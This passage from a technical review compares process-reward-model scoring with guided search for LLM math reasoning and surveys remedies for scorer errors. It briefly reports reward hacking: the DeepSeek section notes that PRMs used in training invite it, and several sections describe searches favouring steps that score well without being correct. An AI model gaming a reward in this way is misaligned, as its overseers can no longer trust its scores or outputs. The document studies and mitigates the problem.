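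| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The search beats the baseline at every level with one solution but does worse at every level with 32. The early lead is partly due to extra computation, because the search chose among eight candidates at each step while the baseline wrote a single solution. Best-of-8 would have been a fairer comparison. With 32 solutions, the search covered fewer problems than the baseline despite generating roughly eight times as many steps.

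Coverage is a hard test for a beam search, though, because the finished solutions often share their early steps and so tend to be right or wrong together more than independent solutions do. The search might still return a better answer for someone who needs only one. Yu and colleagues justify the measure on the grounds that coverage limits how accurate any later choice among the solutions can be, and that it equals accuracy when a program can check every result, as with formal proofs.

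They examined failed runs of the value-model search with 64 candidates and eight prefixes kept. In 77 to 89 per cent of these failures, depending on the generator and benchmark, the generator had proposed valid steps and the scorer had discarded all of them. They counted a step as valid if at least one of its trial completions (four on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. A wrong step could therefore count as valid if a completion happened to recover from it, so these figures probably overstate the share of failures caused by the scorer. They didn't repeat this analysis with the PRM.

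They also looked at the choice of first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the scorer's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. Selection failures were most common where valid candidates were rare, as the theorem predicts when $N^\star$ is small and $N^-$ is large.

The deficit was larger on unfamiliar problems. When the training data left out Level 5, the value-model search with 32 solutions trailed by 32.8 points on that level instead of 23.9. Yu and colleagues didn't test larger scorers or more training data, either of which might help. They also found that the Math-Shepherd data were noisy and lacked labels for some steps, which may be why the PRM did worse than the value model.

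### Final answers on 23 problem sets

Cinquin and colleagues used a Qwen generator and the scorer released by Zhang and colleagues. They compared methods by the accuracy of the final answer, so their results don't depend on how varied the finished solutions are.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates | 71.6 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates | 71.2 |
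| Beam search, 4 prefixes kept | 71.8–71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 |
| Perfect choice among the 8 solutions | 79.8 |

Greedy search was significantly worse than best-of-8, and increasing its candidates from six to 20 didn't help. Beam search was not significantly different from best-of-8 but used more tokens. Best-of-8 scored seven points below a perfect choice among the eight solutions, so the scorer often ranked a wrong solution first even when given complete solutions.

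One benchmark, MMLU-STEM, pulls down the average for Monte Carlo tree search, which scored 31.7 per cent there while best-of-8 scored 74.0. On the other 22 benchmarks, tree search averaged 73.0 per cent and best-of-8 averaged 72.6. This search uses only the scores of finished solutions, so its better results are consistent with the idea that the scores of unfinished solutions cause much of the problem.

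The researchers also measured how well step scores predicted whether the final answer would be right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect scorer would show some decline, because the generator can still make a mistake in the last ten steps. The correlation was also lower, at most depths, on benchmarks other than GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the scorer's training problems. This is better evidence of a flaw in the scorer. All these results come from one generator and one scorer, although Cinquin and colleagues expect other scorers with the same weaknesses to behave similarly.

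### Budget and difficulty

Snell and colleagues saw some of this in 2024, when they tested a PaLM 2 model on 500 MATH problems with budgets of up to 256 solutions. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search, which looked one or three steps ahead, generally did worst for the same amount of computation.

They sorted problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them unaided. In the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget rose from 4 to 256. In the next two, it consistently beat best-of-N, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. They argue that the scorer is mostly right on easy problems, so a stronger search mainly exploits its remaining errors, while on harder problems the generator needs guidance to find a correct solution.

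This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that search lost more ground on harder problems, because the two studies measured different things. On an easy problem, independent solutions are mostly right, so search has little room to improve accuracy and could reduce it. On a hard problem, 32 independent attempts are more likely to include a rare success than 32 attempts that share a few beginnings, even if nobody could tell which attempt succeeded.

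Snell and colleagues also read the solutions that the search produced. Some ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others were only one or two steps long. They had first tried a scorer trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N easily exploited it, probably because the solutions in that dataset came from a GPT-4 model, not PaLM 2. By choosing the search settings separately for each difficulty group, they nearly beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation needed to estimate difficulty, for which they used 2,048 solutions per problem.

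### Why DeepSeek gave up on both methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs and tree search while developing its R1 reasoning model and used neither in the final system. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for dropping PRMs:

- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to establish whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
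- A PRM used in training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes further resources and complicates the process.

One problem with Monte Carlo tree search is that text has far more possible continuations than chess. The researchers capped how far the search could extend each node, but this could trap it in a local optimum. The search also relied on a value model at every step, and they found it hard to train one good enough for the generator to keep improving. They add that long reasoning often revises earlier steps, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final result.

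These objections mostly concern using the methods in training. In the same appendix, DeepSeek accepts that a PRM can rank finished solutions or assist a guided search, and that tree search can improve results at run time with an already trained value model. DeepSeek also warns that its failures don't prove the approaches can't work.

R1's results also show that a scorer can have little to add when the generator is strong. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a single solution was right 79.8 per cent of the time, and majority voting got 86.7 per cent of the problems right. At least one of 64 solutions was right for 90.0 per cent of the problems, so a perfect scorer choosing among them would have solved one more problem than the vote did.

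### Searches that win

Guided search has also beaten best-of-N. In *GPRM*, the scorer judges each step along with a full continuation. Greedy search with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and a 4-billion-parameter scorer averaged 55.0 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with about 50 per cent for best-of-8, but used about 60 per cent more tokens.

Without the continuations, the same scorer reached only 48.6 per cent in guided search and 47.8 in best-of-8. Another scorer, R-PRM, did no better in guided search (49.4) than in best-of-8 (49.6). Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from giving the scorer the continuations of each step. This agrees with the finding that scores are most reliable near the end of a solution. Snell and colleagues got poor results from looking ahead, but they looked at most three steps ahead.

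Gadetsky and colleagues also beat best-of-N, but only with generators much smaller than their scorer. Chegini and Feizi's successful searches likewise used scorers many times the size of the generator. Yu and colleagues instead initialized their scorers from the generators. A scorer that knows much more than the generator, or can read a finished continuation, probably has fewer errors for a search to exploit, but the successful cases are too few and too different to establish this.

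### Rationale-based scorers

None of these studies tested a scorer that uses generated rationales. The nearest evidence comes from *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), which compares two kinds of score in the same beam search. One was the generator's average log-probability per token over the whole text so far, and the other came from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data. The search kept k prefixes and sampled k continuations of each, so k = 4 gave up to 16 candidates per round. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MR-BEN, a test of 5,975 questions in ten subjects.

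| Generator | Probability, k = 1 | Probability, k = 4 | PRM, k = 1 | PRM, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Scoring with the PRM improved accuracy for all three generators. Scoring by probability didn't improve it for any of them, and accuracy fell by 5.4 points with Llama and 3.9 with Mistral, although both losses are less than two standard errors. There is no selection at k = 1, so the PRM's gains are measured against a single ordinary solution. Dalal and colleagues didn't compare these results with best-of-N or majority voting using the same amount of computation.

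They explain the difference by the ratio of the quality gap $\Delta$ to the scorer's noise $\sigma$. In their analysis, search helps for up to

$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates, of which one is good, and may do harm beyond that. A gap of 2.33 times the noise gives a limit of 16. But this is only roughly the point at which the best bad candidate's expected score overtakes the good one's. With 16 candidates and that gap, the good one still wins about 70 per cent of the time, while a random choice would find it 6 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and good steps score higher on average, choosing the highest score can't be worse than choosing at random. If the losses with Llama and Mistral are real, the probability score must have systematically favoured some kinds of bad reasoning.

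Unlike this setup, RATIONALYST conditions its probabilities on a rationale and computes them only for the new step, which can have little influence on an average over the whole text. Its search also chose among only three candidates, which left few opportunities to exploit the scorer. Its published gains therefore can't show what would happen with 16 or 64 candidates.

Selecting candidates by any score, including one based on a rationale, favours those the score overrates. A bad rationale also affects the scores of every candidate in the round. A wider beam helps little if all its prefixes receive similar bad rationales. Writing a new rationale in each round should at least stop a single bad one from affecting the whole solution.

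A wide search could also find steps that score well without advancing the solution. If the rationale is to add the clips for April and May, the candidate "Now we add the clips for April and May" repeats the rationale's words and contains no number that could be improbable, so it might well outscore the actual calculation, "48 + 24 = 72". Such a sentence may rarely appear among three candidates, but it is much more likely to appear among 64.

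Other findings apply less directly to RATIONALYST. The decline in correlation at early steps concerns scorers that forecast success, whereas a rationale only has to suggest a sensible next step. RATIONALYST needs no step labels, so it avoids the difficulty of labelling steps that DeepSeek described, but not the difficulty of defining them. Nobody has reported using RATIONALYST's scores as a training reward, so we don't know how reliable they would be under reinforcement learning.

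### Signs of overfitting

Most of the warning signs require a few hundred problems with known answers and a comparison of several search widths.

- **Scores rise while accuracy stays flat or falls.** The average score of the chosen solutions almost always rises with more candidates, so it is no evidence of improvement by itself.
- **Coverage is lower than with plain sampling.** The comparison should use the same number of finished solutions. A small deficit is normal for a beam whose solutions share steps, but a deficit that grows with the budget suggests that the scorer is discarding good paths.
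- **A small trial shows no gain.** Dalal and colleagues suggest comparing k = 2 with k = 1 before paying for anything wider.
- **The top scores are nearly tied.** This check needs no answers. In one subject, Dalal and colleagues found that the best two candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44 per cent of 2,770 selections. In one case, a wrong path beat the correct one by 0.009. Near-ties are harmless when both candidates are good, so someone should read a sample of them.
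- **The text becomes strange.** Repeated statements, very short solutions and steps that only announce what comes next are all worth looking for among the highest-scoring results.

Dalal and colleagues also found that, on 25 problems that a single sample solved and the wide search got wrong, the search's wrong path consistently scored higher than the sample's correct one. This comparison is less useful than it looks because a search picks high-scoring paths whether they are right or wrong. The same check should include problems that only the search solved.

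## Reducing the damage from scorer errors

Researchers have tried to limit this damage by making the search depend less on any single score and by retraining the scorer so that it makes fewer errors for the search to find.

### Keeping a varied beam

An ordinary beam search keeps the highest-scoring prefixes even if they are all versions of the same mistake. The maximin search of Joo and Klabjan balances high scores against variety. From all the candidates in a round, it keeps the set $S$ of $m$ prefixes that maximises

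$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is the scorer's rating of prefix $i$ and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two prefixes, computed from the scorer's internal activations. Identical prefixes have a similarity of 1 and very different ones a similarity near 0. The penalty is therefore $Bm$ for $m$ identical prefixes and only about $B\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ unrelated ones.

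Suppose a search is working out how many clips Natalia sold in May and can keep two prefixes. Two wordings of the wrong step "48 × 2 = 96" score 0.84 and 0.83 and have a similarity of 0.95. The correct step "48 / 2 = 24" scores 0.81 and has a similarity of 0.3 to each wrong one. With $B = 0.1$, the two wrong prefixes get 1.67 − 0.20 = 1.47 after the penalty for similarity. The higher-scoring wrong prefix and the correct one get 1.65 − 0.16 = 1.49, so the search keeps those two.

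The penalty comes from the assumption that the scorer makes similar errors on similar prefixes. If $B$ limits the size of the error function (in a technical sense), the penalty equals the largest total error that the chosen set could have. The search therefore picks the set with the highest worst-case true value, hence the name maximin. With $m = 1$, every prefix gets the same penalty, so the rule doesn't change a greedy search.

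Joo and Klabjan tested the method with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator and with Phi-3.5-mini. Both guided searches kept a number of prefixes equal to a quarter of the budget and sampled four continuations of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two of the four benchmarks.

| Generator and test | Budget | Best-of-N | Ordinary guided search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
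| Qwen, MATH-500 | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 16 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 64 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 16 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| Phi, AIME 2024 | 64 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 17 to 35 per cent over ordinary guided search. A few results with small counts of correct answers dominate these averages. On AIME 2024, for example, the Qwen generator went from 8 correct answers in 90 attempts to 15, a relative gain of 88 per cent. Averaging the relative gains in the paper's results for each generator and budget gives 3, 9, 26 and 28 per cent, which doesn't match the abstract. The average absolute gain over all 16 settings is 2.1 percentage points.

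Joo and Klabjan also say that maximin search outperformed the other methods in 14 of the 16 settings, but four of those 14 were ties. The more useful result may be that it never did worse than best-of-N and was 1.4 points ahead on average, since ordinary guided search often does worse than best-of-N. They didn't compare maximin search with majority voting.

The method needs no training, and choosing the set added only 0.27 per cent to the running time at a budget of 16. Accuracy depends on the size of $B$, which Joo and Klabjan estimate from how much the step scores vary within each solution. This gave 79 per cent accuracy on a sample of 100 MATH problems, while fixed values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave 71, 78, 77 and 74 per cent. The paper reports both 76 and 71 per cent for ordinary guided search on these problems, so it's hard to say how much a badly chosen $B$ would reduce accuracy.

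### Taking steps back

A beam search can't recover a prefix that it has discarded. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes VGB, a method that can delete its latest step and try another. The searches so far look for the highest-scoring solution, while VGB tries to draw good solutions about as often as the generator would write them if it wrote only good ones. More precisely, the chance of drawing a solution should be proportional to the generator's probability for it times its reward.

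They give an example in which beam search fails even though every score is exact. A solution is a string of 20 digits, and the generator picks each one at random from 0 and 1. A string that starts with 1 earns a reward of about 0.002. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. After ten digits, a prefix that starts with 0 has an expected reward of about 0.001, half that of a prefix that starts with 1. There are 512 such prefixes that start with 1, so a beam of 512 or fewer discards everything that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 0.002. With 40 digits, the beam would have to be wider than 524,288. A sampler with the same scores and the target described above earns the full reward at least a third of the time.

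The example depends on partial credit. If every answer is either right or wrong and the forecasts are exact, the best next step always has at least as high a forecast as the prefix it extends, so a greedy search that considers every possible next step will always reach a right answer. Errors in the scores are therefore the more serious concern for ordinary mathematics problems.

Small errors can build up even when a program samples steps instead of always taking the one with the highest score. In another of their examples, the generator writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and any string without a *c* is right. The scorer is exact, except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by, say, 10 per cent. A sampler that only moves forward will then write *a* 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. A string of 10,000 letters will contain about 5,238 *a*'s, when an exact scorer would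 give about 5,000, give or take 50. Every string is still right, but hardly any have a number of *a*'s that would be likely with an exact scorer.

VGB moves at random between prefixes. From the current prefix $s_{1:t}$, it chooses among all possible next steps $s$ and a step back, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

$$\text{add } s:\; P_{\text{LM}}(s \mid x, s_{1:t})\,\hat V(s_{1:t}, s) \qquad\qquad \text{go back}:\; \hat V(s_{1:t})$$

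Here $\hat V$ is the scorer's estimate of the expected reward, which is the probability of success when answers are either right or wrong. Half the time VGB stays where it is, for technical reasons. The forward weights add up to the average score of the generator's possible next steps, so a step back is more likely than a step forward when those steps score worse on average than the prefix. In the earlier worked example, the wrong prefix "96 clips" scored 0.84 and its continuations averaged 0.38, so VGB would go back 69 per cent of the time when it moved. From "24 clips", which scored 0.81 and whose continuations averaged 0.65, it would go back 55 per cent of the time when it moved.

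The program visits an overrated prefix more often, but the inflated score also makes the program more likely to go back from it. In the long run these effects cancel, so how often the program reaches one finished solution compared with another depends only on the generator's probabilities and the scores of the finished solutions.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove this assuming that the program can check finished solutions exactly and that every other score is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. For solutions of $H$ steps, the results come as close as desired to the target after roughly $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. A run may stop at an unfinished prefix, so the program may have to repeat it about $H$ times, although a small change to the method avoids this extra factor. VGB goes back half the time even with exact forecasts, which helps explain why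 it needs so many moves.

These conditions are hard to meet, because a prefix that can't succeed must score exactly zero, and checking a mathematics answer exactly usually means knowing it already. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore also prove a weaker result that requires scores to be accurate only on average and doesn't require an exact check at the end. VGB then gives most of the target's typical solutions a probability not too far below what they should have, but the bound on the number of moves grows as $H^5$.

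Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on balanced brackets, test cases for a Python function and sentences without the letter e, but not on mathematics problems. On the Python task, the lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target better than those of the forward-only sampler, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. There was no clear difference in the types of object in the test cases. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits require extra computation.

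### Relying less on the scores

Yu and colleagues had found that the value-model search discarded many valid steps, and they tried two simpler changes to it. In the first, the search drew the surviving prefixes at random by the same rule as Xie and colleagues, in which a higher $\tau$ gives the scores less influence. In the second, the generator finished each candidate once, the same scorer rated the finished solution, and the search used a weighted average of that rating and the candidate's original score.

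They measured how often a round with any valid prefixes kept at least one. The table gives the change in this rate, in percentage points, for the DeepSeekMath generator with 64 candidates per round and eight prefixes kept. In the last two columns, the training data excluded the difficulty level being tested.

| Change | GSM8K | MATH | Unfamiliar Level 4 | Unfamiliar Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
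| Random draw, τ = 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random draw, τ = 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random draw, τ = 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| Finished solution, weight 0.5 | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Finished solution, weight 0.75 | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Finished solution, weight 1 | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

The scores should lie roughly between 0 and 1, so at $\tau = 10$ a prefix that scores 0.9 is only about 8 per cent more likely to be drawn than one that scores 0.1. Yet eight prefixes drawn almost at random in this way were more likely to include a valid one than the eight that scored highest. This is probably because the highest-scoring prefixes resemble one another, which is the problem that maximin search addresses.

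One valid prefix among eight counts as a success here, and Yu and colleagues don't report final accuracy for either method, so the result doesn't show that random choice gives better answers. Random draws need no extra completions, while finishing every candidate means writing 64 per round. Ignoring the candidate's own score worked best, which agrees with the results of *GPRM* for full continuations.

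### Removing the reward for length

The length bias that *CoLD* (July 2025) found in trained PRMs appeared even when the longer version of a step had the same content as the shorter one. The researchers approach this with a counterfactual question: what would the PRM's score be if the step had the same length but none of its correctness? Whatever remains must come from length, so they subtract it. No dataset contains such a step, so they have to estimate its score. The corrected score is

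$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score and $\ell$ is the step's length in tokens. The value $b$ comes from a second model, the bias estimator, $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The bias estimator receives the step with random noise added, which is meant to hide the content and leave surface features such as length. During joint training, one term pushes the PRM's scores towards having no correlation with length, another pushes $b$ towards a strong correlation, and labels for correct and incorrect steps keep $r\,\sigma(b)$ informative.

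The formula, which can be rewritten as $(r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\ell$, fits the counterfactual argument only loosely. If $\sigma(b)$ is larger for long steps, the first term raises the score of a long step whenever $r$ is above $c$, and only the length penalty counteracts this. The training also allows a strong correlation between $b$ and length, whether positive or negative. The method therefore has to be justified by its results.

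The next table gives those results for best-of-16 with solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, averaged over MATH-500 and GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Average length of chosen solution |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 57.9 | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 58.2 | 398 |
| Bias estimator and penalty, PRM unchanged | 60.1 | 315 |
| Joint training, no penalty | 60.7 | 366 |
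| Full method | 61.5 | 258 |

The gain was only about 1.1 points with each of two smaller generators. The version that leaves the PRM unchanged also works with existing scorers. It raised the average from 59.5 to 61.7 for the scorer released by Zhang and colleagues, but only from 59.4 to 59.9 for one trained on the Math-Shepherd data. In all these tests, the scorer was used to choose among finished solutions. A step-by-step search might benefit more, because the bias affects every round, but the paper doesn't test one.

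### Training against a corrupter

A search can find mistakes that a fixed training set doesn't contain. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains the scorer together with a second model, the corrupter, that turns correct steps into wrong ones. The scorer's reward is 1 for a right judgement and -1 for a wrong one. The corrupter's reward is 1 if the scorer accepts a wrong step, 0 if the scorer catches it, and -1 if the step is still correct. As the scorer improves, the corrupter has to introduce subtler errors.

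Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and take turns, each training for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the scorer's examples are original correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the corrupter, so that the scorer doesn't forget errors it has already learned to catch. A program decides whether a changed step is still correct by comparing it with a reference solution, so the method needs worked solutions but no step labels. The program could mark a correct step as wrong because it differs from the reference.

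In a search with up to five candidates per step, Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest other PRM, and 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. But the printed averages are unreliable. For the Gemma-3-27B generator, they imply a lead of 12.6 points over the best competing PRM, ReST-MCTS, while a simple average of the five benchmark scores gives a lead of 1.9 points. The lead calculated this way is between 1.8 and 2.9 points for all four generators.

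The individual results do support the claim about unfamiliar problems. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the new scorer was no better than ReST-MCTS, whichever generator was used. On the other four benchmarks, it scored 2.7 to 3.7 points higher on average. With GPT-OSS-120B, a generator about 15 times the scorer's size, it also beat a vote over five solutions by about eight points. This is unusual because most of the successful guided searches described so far used scorers larger than their generators.

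More training of this kind seems worthwhile, since *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) found that the scores of five open PRMs were sensitive to changes that don't affect correctness. But the corrupter only produces wrong steps, so a scorer trained against it doesn't learn to give lower scores to true statements that make no progress. A search can exploit those too.

### What each remedy requires

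| Remedy | Retraining | Extra computation in the search | Labels or known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin search | None | Almost none | None |
| Backtracking (VGB) | None, given a forecast of success | Many more moves | An exact final check, for the strong guarantee |
| Random draws | None | None | None |
| Finishing each candidate | None | One completion per candidate | None |
| CoLD | The bias estimator, and preferably the PRM | One small extra model | Labels for correct steps |
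| Adversarial training | The whole scorer | None | Worked reference solutions |

For someone who already has a PRM and uses beam search, maximin search looks like the best method to try first, because it takes little compute and has been tested on final answers. CoLD and adversarial training change the scores, so in principle either could be combined with it.

### Remedies for a rationale-based score

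None of these papers tests a likelihood score conditioned on a rationale, like the one in RATIONALYST. Adversarial training suits this score poorly, because training the probability model to prefer correct steps to corrupted ones would require worked solutions and lose much of the advantage of learning from unlabelled text. CoLD's bias estimator also needs correctness labels. Its length penalty needs no labels, but a summed log-probability already favours short steps, so the penalty would have to become a bonus for longer steps.

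Backtracking has a more basic problem, because a rationale-based score compares possible next steps but doesn't measure how good the prefix before them is. VGB sets its chance of going back by comparing the score of a prefix with the scores of its continuations. Suppose each new step multiplies the prefix's score by the step's probability with the rationale, divided by its probability without it. If the generator and the probability model are the same network, as in RATIONALYST, the weights for moving forward always add up to the prefix's score. VGB would then go back half the time from every prefix, so backtracking would need a separate forecast of success.

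Random draws would be easy to add to RATIONALYST's greedy search. With log-probabilities as scores and $\tau = 1$, each candidate's chance of being chosen is proportional to its probability given the rationale. In the earlier example with scores of −5.0, −9.5 and −11.0, the search would choose the correct sum 99 per cent of the time. At $\tau = 5$ it would do so only 59 per cent of the time. The search keeps only one prefix, so it would have no alternative to return to after a wrong choice.

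Maximin search would have no effect on a greedy search either, but in a wider beam it could limit the damage from a single bad rationale. The similarity measure would have to include the rationale along with the steps, so that candidates scored with the same rationale count as similar even when their wording differs. The beam would then be less likely to fill up with steps that all depend on one bad rationale. The search would still have to compare scores computed from different rationales, and subtracting each step's log-probability without the rationale would probably make those scores only partly comparable.
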